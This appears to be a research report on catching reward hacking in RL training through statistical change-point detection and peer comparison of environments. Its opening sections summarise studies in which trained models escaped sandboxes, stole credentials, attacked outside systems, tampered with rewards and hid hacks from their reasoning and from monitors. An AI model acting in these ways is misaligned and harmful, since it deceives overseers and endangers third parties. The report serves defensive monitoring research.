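Anthropic also tested what happens when faulty environments stay in training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 real environments. Models had hacked some of these in earlier training runs, and quality reviewers had judged the rest hackable.

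The researchers then put the model through simulated cybersecurity tests, in which another language model made up the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The checkpoint that training started from never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

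The same model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or any reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, and one of them commented that its misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. A laboratory that misses hackable environments during training therefore can't rely on noticing the resulting misalignment afterwards.

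All 80 environments in the experiment were hackable, a far higher share than in Anthropic's production mix, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm one missed environment would do among thousands of sound ones. Reward hacking also doesn't always lead to such severe behaviour, as the title of another study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, indicates. That study's survey of earlier work includes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce a previous Anthropic result with openly available models. Those models learned to hack consistently, but the evidence of wider misalignment was mixed.

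### Rewards that depended on the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of planned cheating. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model can learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning from affecting rewards, but has not always succeeded.

In around 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, the reward code had access to the model's reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises this error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4.6 also had a separate error of the same kind, which affected less than 0.01% of samples.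 Anthropic traced the leak it found in spring 2026 to several misconfigurations in its environment software.

This kind of fault may not show up in a reward curve, because the grader still checks the answers and the pass rate still rises as the model gets better at the tasks. Comparing environments may not reveal it either. According to a passage that a reader quoted under Redwood's post, the error affected three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. If most environments in one of these areas had the fault, each would look normal compared with the others in that area.

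Redwood Research argued that Anthropic could have caught the error with little effort by looking at 100 random examples of the exact input to its reward code. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected episode is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or 99.98%. If 0.01% are affected, the chance is 1%, and it takes about 30,000 examples to reach 95%. Redwood acknowledged that the rarer error would have been harder to spot, and that the person checking would need to know that reasoning was supposed to stay out of the reward.

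Redwood also proposed an automatic test: change the reasoning in some rollouts, leave everything else alone and see whether the reward changes. This would detect the fault directly, whatever the reward curve looks like. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks. It described its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as speculation.

Google has estimated what this kind of exposure can do, by analysing a small existing training run in which the model's reasoning affected the reward. The run was not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

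| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. If the first row fairly measures the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

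Anyone counting suspicious words in the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. Unlike the reasoning, reward statistics don't depend on the model being open about what it does. If a cheat makes the pass rate jump, the jump is the same size whether or not the model mentions the cheat.

### What the laboratories have not published

Anthropic has also searched its training record for the source of a problem it discovered later. In four incidents, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and some of the models misread strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found similar biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but this reasoning did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic took this as a sign that its environments do not directly reward such reasoning, and it found no single root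 cause.

This is similar to monitoring a reward curve, but it tracks how often a behaviour occurs instead of how much reward the model earns. As with an averaged reward curve, a flat overall rate could hide a rise in a few environments.

The investigation also provided a rare public example of a detector missing incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no further cases as serious. It also tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated.

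These results concern dangerous actions, mostly in tests. No laboratory appears to have published similar results for faulty environments, such as how many known faults its checks catch or how many sound environments they wrongly flag.

No laboratory appears to have stated publicly that it tracks rewards by environment or by supplier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's new tools respond to what models do. The tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Laboratories may well keep detailed reward records without discussing them. Anthropic traced its reasoning error to three areas of work, so it evidently has some way of linking episodes to environments.

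Anthropic may already have the data to test how often a hacked environment's reward curve stands out. Models hacked some of the 80 environments during real training runs, and the company presumably kept the rewards from at least some of those runs. It could compare the hacked environments' curves with those of similar environments that passed certification after the freeze.

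## Statistical theory: detecting a change in one reward stream

To tell whether a hacked environment's reward curve stands out, a laboratory first needs a rule for deciding when a curve has changed. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. Factories faced it in the 1920s, when they wanted to know quickly that a machine had started making bad parts. In the online version, the laboratory applies the rule after every training step and either raises an alarm or waits for more data.

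Two numbers describe how well a rule works. The average run length is the expected number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of steps between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

The oldest rule, from Shewhart, raises an alarm when the latest observation falls outside fixed limits. It ignores all earlier observations, so it can be very slow to detect a small change, as Halme and Koivunen explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

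### Page's cumulative sum

Page's method, known as CUSUM, adds up evidence over many steps. Suppose an environment gets $n$ rollouts per step, and $x_t$ of them pass at step $t$. The pass rate is $p_0$ before the change and a higher value $p_1$ afterwards. Each step gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the observed count is under $p_1$ than under $p_0$:

$$\ell_t = x_t \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n - x_t)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

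The running total is

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

and the alarm goes off when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$. Without the floor at zero, a long normal stretch would build up a large negative total, which a real change would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

Suppose each step has 64 rollouts, the normal pass rate is 30% and the suspected new rate is 50%. If four successive steps have 19, 22, 31 and 33 passes, their scores are −5.4, −2.9, +4.7 and +6.4. The running total, which is not allowed to fall below 0, is then 0, 0, 4.7 and 11.2. With a threshold of 9.2, the alarm goes off at the fourth step.

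### The trade between run length and delay

A threshold of $b = \ln\gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$. After the change, the score averages

$$I = n\,d(p_1, p_0), \qquad d(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

per step. Here $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the two pass rates, and $I$ is the information per step. The total has to climb to $\ln\gamma$ at this speed, so

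$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

For very long run lengths, no rule can do better than this to a first approximation. With 64 rollouts per step, the approximate delays in steps are:

| Shift in pass rate | Information per step | Run length 1,000 | Run length 10,000 | Run length 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 5.58 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 30% to 40% | 1.45 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
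| 30% to 35% | 0.37 | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| 30% to 33% | 0.135 | 51 | 68 | 85 |

At a target run length of 10,000 steps, CUSUM detects the shift to 50% in about 2 steps and the shift to 33% in about 68. Halving a small shift roughly quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds much less delay, only 17 steps even in the bottom row.

These delays are approximate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that the expected delay is at most $\ln\gamma/I + V/I^2 + 1$, where $V$ is the variance of a step's score after the change. This bound is 3 steps for the shift to 50% and about 84 for the shift to 33%. The threshold $\ln\gamma$ is also conservative. A laboratory could use simulation to find the lowest threshold that still meets its target, and a normal approximation suggests that this would cut the 68 steps to about 45.

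With an average run length of 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65% over the 10,400 steps for which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any rule with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A laboratory with thousands of environments would get false alarms constantly, so it needs methods for many streams at once.

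### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM needs a value for $p_1$, but nobody knows in advance how far a cheat will raise the pass rate. A detector set for 50% has a negative average score at any true pass rate below 39.7%. If the pass rate shifts only to 35%, the running total keeps falling back to zero and the alarm may take a very long time to come. Setting the detector for a small shift is safer, and a detector set for 33% still detects a jump to 50% in about 6 steps.

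The generalised likelihood ratio avoids the choice by estimating the new pass rate from the data. For every possible starting step $k$, it takes the pass rate since then, $\hat p_{k,t}$, and finds the start that gives the strongest evidence:

$$G_t = \max_{k \le t}\ n(t-k+1)\,d(\hat p_{k,t},\, p_0)$$

To detect only increases, one skips any start for which $\hat p_{k,t}$ is below $p_0$. A naive calculation requires 10,000 comparisons at step 10,000. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to discard starts that can never again give the maximum, which leaves roughly $\ln t$ of them, or about 9 at step 10,000. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward, Romano and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same pruning works for a wide family of distributions, including those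 of pass counts. In its experiments, the amount of computation per step stayed constant on average.

The computation is therefore feasible even for every task in a large run. But searching over all starting steps and pass rates makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so the guarantee for $b = \ln\gamma$ no longer holds. Shin and colleagues note that most of the theory for this method covers only the limit of very rare false alarms. A laboratory would probably have to set the threshold by simulation.

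A Bayesian method gives a probability for each possible date of the last change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, write $r_t$ for the number of steps since then. At each step there is a chance $H$ of a new change, and otherwise the current stretch continues:

$$P(r_t = r+1,\ x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\ x_{1:t-1})\ \pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\ x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\ x_{1:t-1})\ \pi_t^{(r)}\,H$$

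The factor $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the probability of the new count given only the last $r$ steps. A sudden jump makes the new count improbable under every long stretch, so the probability moves to short ones. A reviewer can use the date of the change to decide which rollouts to read first. But the laboratory has to guess $H$, the rate at which changes happen. Adams and MacKay set $H$ to 1/250 for measurements from a drilled well and for stock returns, and to 1/1,000 for weekly counts of mining disasters.

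The faster approach depends on when the change comes. Halme and Koivunen simulated CUSUM, two versions of an older Bayesian test, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds the evidence over all possible starting steps instead of taking the maximum. All had an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the others were faster when the change came later.

### Detectors with weaker assumptions

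CUSUM's run-length guarantee requires a correct model of the data before the change. An e-detector requires much less. It is a running value $M_t$ that is never negative and satisfies, as long as nothing has changed,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ for deciding when to stop. Suppose the alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $\gamma$. At that moment $M_\tau$ is at least $\gamma$, so the expected time to a false alarm must also be at least $\gamma$.

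Here is a simple e-detector for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\bar R_t$ be the average reward at step $t$, and let $m$ be the highest expected reward that we would accept as normal. Then

$$L_t = 1 + \lambda(\bar R_t - m), \qquad M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

for some fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/m$. The guarantee holds if the expected reward at each step, given everything that happened earlier, is at most $m$. The rollouts within a step can be correlated, partial credit is allowed, and the reward can wander in any way below the ceiling.

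This freedom makes detection slower. With a ceiling of 30% and the largest allowed $\lambda$, the e-detector takes about 18 steps to find a shift to 50%, compared with 2 for CUSUM. For a shift to 33%, the e-detector takes about 117 steps and CUSUM takes 68. The e-detector makes no assumption about how the 64 rollouts in a step are related, so it can't treat them as 64 independent pieces of evidence.

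Shin and colleagues tried a more refined e-detector on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They looked for a change from an average points difference of −1 or worse to one above +1, with a run length of 1,000 games. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The scores varied too much from season to season for a simple model, and rewards in a training run also vary too much for one.

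### Rewards should rise during training

The methods so far test for a departure from a constant pass rate or a fixed ceiling. That is the wrong null hypothesis in reinforcement learning, because training is meant to raise the reward. Suppose a sound environment starts at a 30% pass rate and gains 0.05 percentage points per step. A CUSUM set to detect a shift from 30% to 33% would raise a false alarm after roughly 90 steps, and it would eventually do so for any environment in which the model learns.

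Adams and MacKay assume that the data between changes come from one fixed distribution, so their method would probably split a steady rise into short level stretches. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) modifies the method for data that keep moving away from their original level, by using information about each detected change in later detection. This helps when the baseline has moved, but it doesn't distinguish honest learning from cheating.

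rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for an open-source training monitor, gives an example of a fixed baseline in practice. The monitor measures the variance of the reward over 20 early steps, freezes it, and issues a warning when the current variance is more than three times as large. For a pass-or-fail reward, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 0.25. If the early pass rate is between about 9% and 91%, the variance can never triple, so even a jump from 30% to 100% triggers no warning. If the early pass rate is 5%, honest progress to about 17% is enough to trigger one.

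A detector should instead compare the reward with what it would have been if the environment were sound. Nobody can observe that, so a laboratory has to estimate it.

### Residuals from a forecast

One estimate is a forecast of the reward curve. CUSUM adapts easily to this, because medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem. Hospitals treat patients with different risks, so a rise in deaths may mean only that the patients were sicker. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, describe a risk-adjusted CUSUM in which each patient has a separate expected death rate. With a forecast pass rate $p_t$ for each training step, the score becomes

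$$\ell_t = \theta x_t - n\ln\left(1 - p_t + e^{\theta}p_t\right)$$

where $e^\theta$ is the increase in the odds of passing that the detector should look for. An odds ratio of 1.15 takes a 30% forecast to 33% and a 60% forecast to about 63%.

Forecasts of whole training runs can be quite accurate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve of pass rate against computing time. The curve levels off at a ceiling $A$, and its formula has the same form as the one in *EdgeBench*, with a starting pass rate added. In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the next 50,000. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) obtained a close match by fitting only the first 30% of training steps.

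However, Khatri and colleagues forecast the average over 1,000 held-out maths tasks. The curve for one environment with a few tasks is much harder to forecast because it may jump. Khatri and colleagues also left the earliest part of training out of most fits because including it made the fits less stable. An easy cheat may well appear that early, before there is a usable forecast.

The ceiling $A$ varied by about 2 percentage points between three repeats of the same training method. If a forecast is 2 points too low, at 30% instead of 32%, a normal approximation predicts that a CUSUM set for a 3-point shift will raise a false alarm after about 150 steps on average, and one set for a 10-point shift after about 1,500. Both are far short of the 10,000-step target. The score changes sign about halfway between the forecast and the shifted pass rate, so the CUSUM should be set for a shift more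 than twice as large as the likely forecast error. Even then, it may need a threshold above $\ln\gamma$ to meet the target. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (2025) describes a related chart in which performance counts as adequate if it is within a set fraction of the expected standard.

Changing the training settings makes forecasting harder. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half the rollouts are hacks. It fits a simulator to 10 runs of a small model and applies the simulator to eight training recipes for a larger one. The simulator's forecasts of median onset had an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. If the time a model takes to learn without hacking varies as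 much between repeats, a forecast needs wide limits even when the laboratory has run the same recipe before.

Refitting the forecast as training continues would correct some errors, but it could also hide a fault. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) describes this trade-off for a baseline that takes in older monitoring data. The extra data improve the baseline, but if the detector misses a weak change for long enough, the changed data enter the baseline too. An attacker could exploit this by making the change slowly.

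### Changes in slope

A laboratory can also treat a steady rise in reward as normal and look for a change in its rate. It can do this by subtracting each reward from the next, which turns a steady rise into a constant. *Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions* (2019) likewise transforms data with a linear drift so that a change in the drift becomes an ordinary change-point problem.

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, advise against taking differences, because doing so doubles the variance of the noise. At 64 rollouts and a 30% pass rate, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 points per step, and differencing raises it to 8.1. An extra gain of 0.1 points per step would be almost invisible. They recommend fitting a straight line to earlier data, subtracting it, and testing whether the residuals grow steadily from some step onwards. If $c$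 is the extra slope and $\sigma$ the noise, the delay for one stream is about

$$\left(\frac{6b\,\sigma^2}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With the same threshold of 9.2, an extra 1 point per step takes about 12 steps to detect. An extra 0.1 points per step takes about 57 steps, and by then the reward is nearly 6 points above the old line.

The weakness of a slope test is that it assumes reward follows a straight line. Healthy reward curves often accelerate, sometimes abruptly after hundreds of flat steps, and any S-shaped curve gets steeper until its midpoint. The test works best over short stretches in the middle of a smooth curve, and would give many false alarms on hard tasks that the model is just beginning to solve.

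### Differences from a control set

A laboratory can compare the reward curve with those of other environments in the same run instead of predicting it. *Dynamic change-point detection using similarity networks* (2016) simulates a similar situation, in which the averages of all the sensors rise together until step 25, when some begin to fall. The procedure finds the break by comparing the sensors with one another, even though no average is ever constant.

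Shin and colleagues describe an e-detector for two streams that should have the same distribution. The shared distribution can drift over time without needing to be forecast. But reward on the controls must rise at the same rate as reward on the environment under test. This is a strong requirement because sound tasks differ so much, so most of the effort goes into choosing suitable controls.

The controls add noise. Comparing an environment with one control of the same size doubles the variance, which increases the delay for the 3-point shift from 68 steps to about 137. With 20 controls of that size, the delay is about 72 steps.

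These approaches would respond differently to the same events:

| Event | Fixed baseline | Forecast | Slope test | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady honest learning | Alarm | Quiet if the forecast is right | Quiet | Quiet if controls learn equally fast |
| Honest plateau, then a jump | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm unless controls jump too |
| Model suddenly finds a cheat | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm unless controls share the flaw |
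| Model learns a cheat steadily from the start | Alarm | Quiet if fitted to the same curve | Quiet | Alarm if controls learn more slowly |
| Higher learning rate speeds up every environment | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet if controls respond equally |

A sudden rise in reward gets nearly the same row whether it comes from a legitimate solution or from cheating. A better baseline can remove alarms caused by ordinary progress, but it can't show which of the two the model has discovered.

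### Correlated rollouts

The CUSUM calculations treat 64 rollouts as independent trials, but in practice they might be 16 rollouts on each of four tasks. If the step happens to include four easy tasks, most of the 64 rollouts pass.

Suppose the average pass rate is 30%, but the rates of single tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation between two rollouts of the same task is then $\rho = 0.25^2/(0.3 \times 0.7) \approx 0.30$. With groups of 16, the variance of the step's pass rate is larger than the binomial formula predicts by a factor of

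$$1 + (16-1)\rho \approx 5.5$$

The 64 rollouts carry only about as much information as 12 independent ones, so detecting the 3-point shift reliably takes about 370 steps instead of 68. If the laboratory keeps the old threshold, the average run length is 100 to 200 steps under a normal approximation, instead of at least 10,000. Using 64 different tasks with one rollout each would avoid the problem, but group relative policy optimisation needs several rollouts of the same task.

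### Changes in the task mix and adaptive sampling

A shift in the task mix can look exactly like a change in the model's ability. If half of an environment's tasks have a 60% pass rate and the other half have a 10% pass rate, the average is 35%. If the share of easier tasks rises to 70%, the average rises to 45%, even though the pass rate within each group hasn't changed.

The risk-adjusted CUSUM can correct for this by taking $p_t$ from the tasks that came up at each step. Knowing which tasks came up also removes much of the excess variance from correlated rollouts. But the laboratory needs an expected pass rate for each task, and these take many rollouts to measure. Grouping tasks by approximate difficulty is a compromise that needs fewer rollouts.

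Adaptive sampling causes a worse problem, because the rewards determine which tasks stay in training. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any task whose pass rate had reached 90%. Suppose 40 of an environment's 100 tasks have a pass rate of 95% and the other 60 have a pass rate of 20%. Removing the 40 lowers the average from 50% to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed.

The same rule can also remove the evidence of a cheat, because a broken task leaves the training mix once the model passes it almost every time, perhaps after only one or two suspicious visits. A monitor should therefore track removals as well as rewards. If the model almost never passed a group of tasks and those tasks are then removed within a few visits, the group is worth inspecting, even if the environment's average reward has barely changed.

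The e-detector's guarantee can hold under adaptive sampling because it allows the data to depend on the past. The ceiling $m$ can also change from step to step, but the laboratory must set it after choosing the tasks and before seeing their new rewards, and it must be correct for those tasks.

### Events that move every curve at once

A change to the training software or settings can shift the reward in every environment. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. They compared separate training runs, but the same change made partway through a run would presumably lift many curves together. A change in the learning rate, a larger batch or a longer response limit could have a similar effect. Detectors that treat each environment separately would then all raise alarms at around the same time.

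Subtracting a control set removes much of a global movement, but only if the controls react equally. Suppose a software fix multiplies the odds of passing by 1.5 on every task. An environment at 50% rises to 60%, while a control at 5% rises only to 7.3%. The difference in pass rates widens by 7.7 points, which CUSUM would find within a few dozen steps at most. In log-odds, both rise by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A real change in settings probably won't affect every task this evenly, so controls should match the monitored environment in pass rate as well as in type of task.

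When a laboratory makes a planned change, it can log the step and restart its detectors with a new baseline. The restart sets the running total back to zero, so a fault that begins soon afterwards takes longer to find. If the model starts exploiting a broken grader at the same step as the planned change, the higher reward becomes part of the new baseline.

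## Comparing an environment with its peers: methods and results from fraud detection

Monitoring with a control set works only if the controls are a fair comparison. Banks have a similar problem with payment cards, because a large purchase may be normal for one customer and a sign of theft for another. In 2001, the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand proposed peer group analysis as a solution. The bank finds the accounts that have behaved most like a given account in the past, and flags that account if its behavior later differs from theirs.

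### How peer groups work for payment cards

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tested the method on real transactions. They described each account by the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how evenly the purchases were spread over 17 kinds of merchant and cash withdrawal. They calculated these three numbers for eight successive periods, giving 24 per account, and rescaled them so that no period dominated. An account's peers were the 100 active accounts with the most similar numbers.

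Every midnight, they calculated the same three numbers for the past seven days and measured how far each account was from its peers:

$$D = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^{T}\, C^{-1}\, (y-\mu)}$$

Here $y$ holds the account's three numbers, $\mu$ is the peers' average and $C$ is the peers' covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula gives the Mahalanobis distance, which can be large even when no single number is extreme. Suppose that in sound environments, larger gains in pass rate tend to come with longer rollouts, with a correlation of 0.6. An environment 1.5 standard deviations above its peers' average on both measures has a distance of 1.7. An environment with the same gain but rollouts 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average has a distance of 3.4.

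The data covered about 4,000 accounts over four months. None had any fraud in the first three months, and thieves used 6% of them in the fourth. Weston and colleagues plotted the share of frauds missed against the share of accounts flagged each day, and compared the result with a detector that used every other account as the peer group. They concluded that comparing accounts with their peers can reveal frauds that don't stand out from the whole population. They also warned that some accounts have no good peers, and proposed measuring the quality of an account's peer group by the average squared distance between the account and its peers over time. A laboratory could use the same measure to find environments that need a different check.

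Fraud was far more common in this sample than it is among cards in general. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) cites an estimate that 0.04% of active accounts are fraudulent in a given month. It also gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9% of that detector's flags are correct. If 6% of records were fraudulent, about 86% would be. Accidental faults in training environments may be common enough for the 86% figure to be the better guide, since Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production mix. Deliberate poisoning is presumably much rarer, so nearly all the alarms in a search for it would be false.

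### Choosing peers for an environment

A new environment lacks the three months of clean history that the card accounts had. If its grader is broken from the start, matching on the early reward curve would pair it with other environments that the model learns quickly, some of which may be broken too. A laboratory can match on past behaviour if it used the environment to train an earlier model and trusts those results. Otherwise it has to rely mostly on features it can record before training. Weston and colleagues mention two precedents in fraud detection: comparing employees who have the same job description, and an IBM system for health-care fraud that groups cases by geography and medical speciality.

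Four features seem most useful for environments:

| Feature | Reason to match on it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Practice on one kind of task can speed up learning on similar tasks | Broad labels such as "coding" cover very different tasks |
| Starting pass rate | It strongly affects learning time | A lenient grader makes hard tasks look easy |
| Episode length (steps per rollout) | Long tasks offer more chances to fail | A cheat can shorten the rollouts |
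| Grader type | Unit tests, exact answers and model judgements have different errors | Peers with the same grader code share its bugs |

A lenient grader can inflate the starting pass rate used to choose an environment's peers. Suppose the model can solve 5% of an environment's tasks, but the grader also passes 30% of wrong answers. The measured pass rate is then 33.5%, so the laboratory would compare the environment with much easier ones. It could reduce this risk by also asking people to estimate how hard the tasks are.

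Peers should also be active at the same time. Weston and colleagues tested only accounts with transactions that day, and used only peers with at least one transaction in the past week. If an environment is added to a run at step 5,000, the model is already more capable than it was at the start, so the environment's first 500 steps are not comparable with the first 500 steps of an environment that was there from the beginning.

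### When the peers have the same fault

Faulty peers can hide a faulty environment by pulling the group's average towards it and widening the group's spread. Statisticians call this masking. Faulty peers can also make a sound environment look abnormal, which is called swamping.

Weston and colleagues reduced masking by comparing each peer with its own peer group and keeping only the 75% that were closest to their groups. The method suits card fraud, where thieves usually attack accounts separately. It may fail for environments, because one bug in a shared grader can affect dozens of them at once, and each would then look normal beside the others.

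A simpler protection is to replace the mean and standard deviation with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the peers from their own median. The robust score of an environment with value $x$ is

$$z_{\text{rob}} = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

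Suppose an environment's pass rate rises by 42 percentage points over a period of training, while its ten peers gain 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 38, 41 and 44 points. The last three peers have the same fault as the environment. The peers' mean is 17.9 and their standard deviation is 16.1, so the ordinary score is only 1.5. Their median is 9.5 and their median absolute deviation (MAD) is 3, which gives a robust score of 7.3.

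This protection fails once most of the peers are faulty. If six of the ten share the fault, with gains of 5, 7, 9, 10, 38, 39, 41, 42, 43 and 44, the environment's robust score drops to 0.5. A sound environment that gained 9 points would score −4.0 and look suspiciously slow. Drawing peers from several suppliers and several grader programs makes a faulty majority less likely.

Adding peers makes the estimate of spread more precise but brings in environments that are less alike. For normally distributed data, the spread estimated from the MAD has a typical error of about 37% with 10 peers, 23% with 25 and 12% with 100. Weston and colleagues used 100 peers out of about 4,000, or 2.5%, and the same share of 1,000 environments would be 25. The MAD can be zero, for instance when most peers are stuck at a 0% pass rate, so the formula needs a minimum spread based on sampling noise.

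### Funnel plots for environments of different sizes

The robust score does not account for a pass rate from 100 rollouts being less reliable than one from 6,400. Health regulators account for differences in sample size with funnel plots, which show each hospital's result against its number of patients. The limits around the average narrow as the number of patients grows.

Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe how England's regulator used these methods. For a pass rate $y$, a standard $t$ and $n$ rollouts, the plain score is

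$$z = \frac{y-t}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n}}$$

These limits are often far too narrow for large units, because they allow only for sampling variation. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to a software package, gives an example using lengths of stay at 54 Arizona hospitals. The plain 99% limits flag 25 of the hospitals, though chance alone would lead them to flag fewer than one on average. Limits widened to allow for overdispersion flag nine.

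The additive method of widening assumes that sound units have slightly different true rates, with a standard deviation $\tau$ between them. To estimate it, Spiegelhalter and colleagues first pull in the most extreme scores, a step known as Winsorising. For ten environments and a 10% setting, the highest score takes the value of the second highest, and the lowest takes the value of the second lowest. Then, for $I$ environments with weights $w_i = 1/s_i^2$,

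$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\sum z_i^2 - (I-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}, \qquad z_{\text{wide}} = \frac{y-t}{\sqrt{s^2+\hat\tau^2}}$$

with $\hat\tau^2$ set to zero if the formula gives a negative number.

This invented peer group has ten environments that all started at about 20%. We compare each one with the group's current median, 40%, and treat the rollouts as independent.

| Environment | Rollouts | Pass rate | Plain score | Widened score |
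|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 48% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| B | 100 | 30% | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| C | 400 | 44% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| D | 400 | 34% | −2.4 | −1.3 |
| E | 400 | 41% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| F | 1,600 | 36% | −3.3 | −1.0 |
| G | 1,600 | 45% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| H | 1,600 | 39% | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| I | 6,400 | 37% | −4.9 | −0.8 |
| J | 1,600 | 62% | 18.0 | 5.6 |

With a threshold of 3 in either direction, the plain scores flag F, G, I and J. The estimate of $\tau$ is 3.8 percentage points, and the widened scores flag only J.

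Without Winsorising, J would raise the estimate of $\tau$ to 9.3 points and its own score would drop to 2.3, below the threshold. The 10% setting protects against only one extreme environment at each end of a group of ten. If G were at 60%, G and J would mask each other, so neither would be flagged. A 20% setting would flag both. Given how many environments Anthropic flagged, 10% is probably too low for a collection that nobody has cleaned yet.

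The alternative is a multiplicative adjustment, which widens every limit by the same factor, 2.7 in this example. The limits would then run from 1% to 79% for an environment with 100 rollouts and from 35% to 45% for one with 6,400, compared with about 21% to 59% and 29% to 51% under the additive adjustment. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the additive adjustment usually fits better. Their example is deaths after emergency admission in 168 English hospital trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, later the subject of a public inquiry into poor care, was outside the 99.8% limits with the additive adjustment but inside them with the multiplicative one.

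The regulator also tested its screening by inspecting both the trusts that its statistics rated most at risk and a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the claims of compliance they checked at the high-risk trusts, compared with 13% at the randomly selected ones. The screening doubled the rate at which inspectors found problems, but it missed many that the random inspections found. A laboratory that inspected only flagged environments could not estimate how many faults it was missing.

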